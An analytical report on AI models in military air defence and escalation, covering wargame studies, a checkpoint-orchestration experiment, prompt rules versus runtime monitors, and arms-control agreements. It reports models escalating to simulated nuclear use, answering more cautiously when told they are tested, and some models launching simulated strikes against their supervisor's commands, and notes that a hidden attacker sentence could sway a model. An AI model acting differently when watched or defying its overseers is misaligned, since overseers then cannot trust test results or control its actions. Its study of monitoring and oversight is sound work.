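GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Each deadline was a known last turn, after which the side that was behind would lose, so it was not the same as having 50 seconds to stop a missile. Still, the results show that testers who try a model in only one kind of situation can badly misjudge it.

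### When the model knows it is a test

A single sentence stating that a model is being tested can change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. In half of the trials, the prompt began with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

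That sentence lowered the average from 20.72 to 7.29, and the figure fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.83 to 0.06. The sentence also changed which factors most affected the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, whereas with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anybody. The sentence was unusually blunt and may have worked partly as an instruction to give a humane answer. But if a model can tell that it is being tested, 3,000 clean trials put an upper bound on how often it breaks its rules in tests, and may be only weak evidence of how often it does so in service. Testers should make some trials look as much like ordinary duty as possible, and compare the results with trials in which the model knows it is being tested.

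### The checkpoint experiment

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing rules of engagement in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*. They simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. A small language model received each command and decided which machine should do what. One of its 30 rules prohibited pursuing individuals "outside the checkpoint perimeter without authorization".

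For each command, the system worked like this:

1. A search program compared the command's wording with the rules and picked the three best matches.
2. The model received the command, those three rules and the machines' current positions, and proposed actions.
3. A "judge" checked the proposal against the rules before the machines carried it out. The judge was the same model with different instructions.

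Four models received the same ten commands. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten and took an average of 4.17 seconds. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight according to the judge, or seven under a stricter count that required every rule and action to be exactly right. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst and was the only model to fail the category that tested obedience to the rules.

These results don't cover pursuit, because none of the ten commands ordered one. The nearest test was an order to send everything to the east gate, which would have broken the rule that each gate must keep at least one guard. Even with ten successes out of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. The published percentages fit ten commands only if just one was in the rule-obedience category, and one pass is very weak evidence that the system keeps its rules.

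The search step could miss any rule about borders. If an officer typed "follow that truck down the road", the command would share hardly any words with the rule on pursuit. The search might then pick three other rules, and the model and the judge might not receive the pursuit rule. A rule that must always apply should be in every prompt, and preferably in a separate program as well.

### From a simulated crisis to a real battery

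Failure rates from these games can't be applied to an air-defence battery, because a model playing a president can choose nuclear war from a list, while a battery can fire only the missiles it has at the targets it can track. The games also encourage aggression. Payne made one side the aggressor in every game, told some players that their opportunity might not come again, and scored the result partly by territory, so a model that played its role well would escalate.

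The human players in RAND's wargame also escalated without meaning to. But according to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis scenario. That comparison is more informative than a game without people, though it covers only one scenario and older models.

The results are more relevant to advisory systems like Agent Network, which will offer options to officers under pressure. An officer with two minutes to decide may take the first option. If a sentence about testing can cut a model's willingness to go to war by almost two thirds, the wording of an intelligence report could probably change its advice too. Before relying on such a model, a headquarters should give it the same facts in several wordings and check whether its recommendation stays the same.

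### A rule in the prompt and a rule outside the model

A government could tell a language model in its prompt never to propose a shot across the border, or let the model propose anything and have a runtime monitor block every such shot. The experiments give good reasons to rely on the monitor.

Elbaum and Panter's short instruction showed that a prompt can make a model more careful. This suggests that a different sentence, perhaps one an attacker has hidden in an intercepted message, may make it less careful. Models also sometimes ignore direct orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

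Adding a second model as a judge helps less than it seems to if both are the same model, because the judge will probably misread the same cases. Suppose the first model proposes a forbidden crossing in 10 of every 1,000 cases. A judge that caught 90 percent of these would leave 1, but a judge that caught only 30 percent would leave 7. Solanki and colleagues say that their judge improved reliability, but they did not run the system without it, so their experiment doesn't measure how much it contributed.

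A monitor that compares coordinates with a stored border gives the same result no matter how persuasive the model's argument is. But it works only if it gets its facts from the sensors and every command to the weapons passes through it. If the model fills in the field for whether anyone is aboard the target, the monitor is only checking the model's own output. The monitor also can't check a rule as vague as "no retaliation".

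The prompt is still worth writing carefully, because replacing a blocked proposal takes time. Gemma-2B took 4.17 seconds on average to come up with another, during which a cruise missile flies a kilometre. The prompt can also cover instructions too vague for the monitor, such as looking for an innocent explanation before recommending force.

None of these studies compared the two methods directly. To compare them, a test centre could run the same 3,000 border cases on four versions of the system: one with no rule, one with the rule in the prompt, one with the rule and a judge, and one with a monitor. It should count the forbidden shots each version fires and the permitted shots each version blocks or delays until the missile has got through.

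## Agreeing limits with the other side

The country across the border can't see the battery's rules or test results. Its radar shows an interceptor from the power station only as an armed aircraft flying toward the border at 80 metres per second. When the interceptor is 5 km from the border, that country's officers have about a minute to guess whether it will turn back. If they wrongly guess that it will cross, they may fire at it or at the power station.

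On 9 March 2022 India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by accident. It flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, hurting nobody. India acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan asked why it had not done so at once. Until then Pakistan had only its own radar track and the wreckage to go on, but it did not retaliate.

### What to publish and what to hide

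Publishing a limit can prevent some of these misunderstandings, but attackers also learn where they are safe. If the power station's government announced that it never fires beyond the border, an attacker could gather 30 drones just across the line and send them in together. If it announced that automatic fire reaches only 8 km from the station, a spy drone could circle 9 km out while somebody jammed the duty officer's radio.

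Some of these secrets would not last long anyway. A neighbour who watches the interceptors for a few months will learn where they turn back, and can find out sooner by sending cheap drones toward the border. The number of missiles in the battery, the criteria for recognising an attack and the number of shots before a pause are much harder to observe, and more useful to an attacker.

It makes sense for the government to publish where the system will not go and what it will not do, but to keep secret how it recognises and ranks its targets. The government might promise to keep interceptors and their debris at least 2 km inside the border, never to strike the ground on the other side without a government decision, and to staff a telephone line day and night.

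To keep the 2 km promise, the station has to add its own 890 m margin, so it can't hit a drone until the drone is 2.9 km inside the border. This moves the earliest launch from 279 seconds after detection to 344. Automatic fire starts at 380 seconds, so the duty officer has only 36 seconds to order an earlier shot, down from 101. In return, the neighbour gets 25 seconds of warning if an interceptor enters the 2 km strip and heads for the border. The battery's missiles cover that distance in about three seconds, so the strip does little to make them less alarming.

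As well as publishing their rules, the two sides need to agree on what their forces do when they meet. Turkey publicly announced its 2012 rule and still ended up shooting down a Russian bomber.

### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other, while aircraft flew low over the decks. Both navies worried that somebody would take a mock attack for a real one. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas. Its main requirements are these:

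- Ships must stay well clear of each other and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions.
- They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Aircraft must approach with great caution, and may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
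- Officers from both navies meet every year to go through complaints.

By the usual estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain part of the fall. But relations had worsened again by the early 1980s, and the yearly meetings continued, which suggests that the agreement also helped. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), partly credits the lack of publicity, which let naval officers deal with complaints among themselves.

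The agreement has not stopped deliberate acts. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about 9 metres of the destroyer *Donald Cook*.

A programmer would also struggle with "well clear", because the agreement sets no minimum distance. A 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan is easier to code, since it bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 km of the other side's airspace. That distance would be too large at the power station, where it would leave interceptors only 2 km to work in. Two neighbours would have to negotiate a figure for each stretch of border.

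### Accidental entry, 1989

Admiral Crowe, who had reviewed the *Vincennes* investigation the year before, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities with his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Moiseyev, in June 1989. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990 and covers harmful use of lasers, disruption of the other side's activities in agreed "special caution areas", harmful interference with command and control networks, and accidental entry into the other side's territory.

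Forces operating near the other side's territory must take great care. If any enter it by mistake or through *force majeure*, the two sides contact each other on agreed radio frequencies, using agreed call signs and phrases, and agree how the forces should leave or where they should land. Both governments must settle the incident without threatening or using force, though each keeps its right of self-defence.

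This is the closest model for a stray interceptor. The agreement applies to military equipment as well as personnel, and an interceptor drone arguably qualifies as an aircraft, though a missile in flight probably doesn't. The procedure also assumes a crew who can realise where they are and answer the radio. A version for drones would have to name a control centre to answer instead. It could also simplify the host's response if both sides agreed beforehand that either may shoot down any uncrewed aircraft that strays across, and that neither will treat the entry or the shot as an attack. The owner would lose a cheap drone, and neither side would have to guess at the other's motives.

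The ban on interfering with command networks also looks useful after the Baltic incidents. But "command and control networks" probably does not cover satellite navigation, so a new agreement should mention jamming and spoofing by name.

It is hard to judge how well the 1989 agreement worked. The Soviet Union dissolved less than two years after the agreement took effect, so it operated only briefly under the conditions its drafters had in mind.

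### A proposal for autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set out how such systems should behave around other countries' forces. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of some areas.

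Marking uncrewed vehicles lets the other side know that nobody is aboard to answer a radio call. Markings could also show whether a vehicle may fire without human approval. But they show an opponent which targets it can destroy without killing anybody. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and said it had spared a crewed aircraft flying nearby. President Trump then called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. Knowing which aircraft had a crew may have led Iran to shoot down the drone, but it probably also helped keep the incident small.

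Signalling means that a system announces what it is about to do. For example, an interceptor could broadcast that it will turn back at the agreed line. But an attacker could imitate the broadcast or copy the interceptor's markings, so neither should ever entitle a drone to cross the line. The neighbour should believe the signal only as long as its own radar shows the interceptor doing what it announced.

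No-go areas suit places where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as a demilitarised zone or an airline route. They are also the easiest limits to program, because a geofence can enforce them. The difficulty is political, because a country that relies on drones to make up for having few soldiers gives up more than its neighbour when both sides keep their drones away from the border.

In the earlier sequence, the two batteries began firing on each other when the neighbour shot at an interceptor that was still over the country that launched it. A rule against firing at marked interceptors that stay behind the agreed line would have prevented that shot, if the neighbour had followed it.

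### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible future instrument by consensus.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) explains that the text covers any combination of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target, and kill people in doing so, without an operator stepping in. The text doesn't exempt defensive systems. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the description doesn't depend on what a system was designed for, and that the group considered proposals to make it do so but didn't adopt them.

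A battery that could hit a crewed aircraft therefore probably qualifies, even if it is set to shoot only at drones. It may not qualify if people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. "Any incoming drone" is too broad to count as a specific group, because the machine still picks the target. The text does not ban systems that qualify. Türkiye put on record its understanding that a weapon may protect itself autonomously within limits that a person has authorised.

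The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommended that states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon inside "a defined perimeter". Some of these limits probably survived. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already endorsed limits on targets, duration and scope in an earlier report, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list them among the cuts. Russia, the United States and others got the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair dropped a paragraph on manufacture because delegations could not agree on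 how binding its wording should be.

Even the December wording would not have kept a weapon on its own side of a border. It gave no distances and left each state to define its own perimeter, so a state could have drawn one that took in 20 km of its neighbour's land. As Human Rights Watch notes, the negotiators also narrowed the final text from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The ban on using force across a peaceful border comes from the UN Charter, so the text does little to restrain a battery stationed on one.

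The CCW's review conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st. Its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted finished by the end of 2026. The decision sets a timetable for talks but sets no limits on area, duration or defensive use.

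There is majority support for binding rules. By September, 76 states supported starting negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, and Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria warned that another round of deliberation would not settle anything.

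The ICRC (2026) wants a future treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This proposal, which is still under discussion, would affect retaliation. An incoming cruise missile is clearly military by nature, but a farm lorry carrying a drone launcher is a military target only because of how it is being used, so an automatic strike on it would probably be illegal under such a treaty.

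### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

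An "AI incident" could be anything from a runaway computer program to a stray drone boat, so the two governments will need to agree on what the channel is for. They also need officials who will answer when the other side calls. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China had said the balloon entered because of *force majeure*. The American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart straight after the shootdown, but China declined the call.

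A working hotline could help with slow objects. An attack drone takes more than ten minutes to reach the power station after detection, which is long enough for someone on the other side to call and admit that it is lost. A cruise missile takes just over two minutes, and the other side may need longer than that to find out what happened. The caller also has to be willing to admit a mistake, which the language models in Payne's games never did.

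### Can anyone check a software limit?

The main objection to all such agreements is that a neighbour can't see software limits, such as whether a geofence is on. Even with a copy of the code, it couldn't be sure that the battery was running the same version, and an engineer could load a different one overnight. States are unlikely to hand over the code anyway. At Geneva, Türkiye insisted that the text should not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology.

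Supporters of such agreements reply that the two sides can agree on behaviour instead, and check that. The reply works for some promises much better than for others:

| Promise | What the neighbour can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors stay 2 km inside the border | Flights high enough for its radar | Tomorrow's settings |
| Launchers stay at declared sites | Satellite pictures | Launchers under cover |
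| Interceptors carry an agreed marking or signal | Cameras and radio receivers | Whether an unmarked drone belongs to the other side |
| An officer answers the telephone within two minutes | Test calls at odd hours | Whether the officer is telling the truth |
| No automatic strikes on launch sites | Nothing until a strike happens | The setting itself |

The promise not to retaliate automatically matters most, but it is also the only one that nobody can check in advance. Even after a strike, the neighbour might not be able to tell whether a minister ordered it or the system launched it automatically.

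A neighbour can gather evidence that the system keeps to the agreed limits by watching how it behaves. If the neighbour tracks 300 interceptor flights in a year and none crosses the agreed line, the 3/*n* bound puts the rate of crossings below about 1 percent, but that bound applies only until the next software update.

Orders to human crews can change overnight, just as software can. A Soviet captain who had kept his guns pointed away from American ships for ten years could have received new orders by radio at any time, but the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was still worth having. It helped prevent accidents and showing off, which neither navy wanted. An agreement on autonomous systems could do the same, but it would not protect a country from a neighbour planning a surprise attack. Software adds a new risk, because one update can change every battery on a border at once, including by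 mistake. The two sides could therefore agree to give a few days' notice of any update that changes where their systems fly or fire, much as their navies give notice of dangerous exercises.

Physical limits are easier to trust than software limits. The battery's missiles fly at most 18 km and their wreckage scatters up to 2 km, so a launcher 20 km inside the border couldn't reach the neighbour whatever its software did. That would mean moving it 8 km behind the power station. From there, it could still fire twice at a cruise missile that the radar detects 20 km beyond the border, but only once at a missile first detected at the border. A launcher on a lorry can drive those 8 km back in a quarter of an hour, but a satellite or radar aircraft might detect the move.
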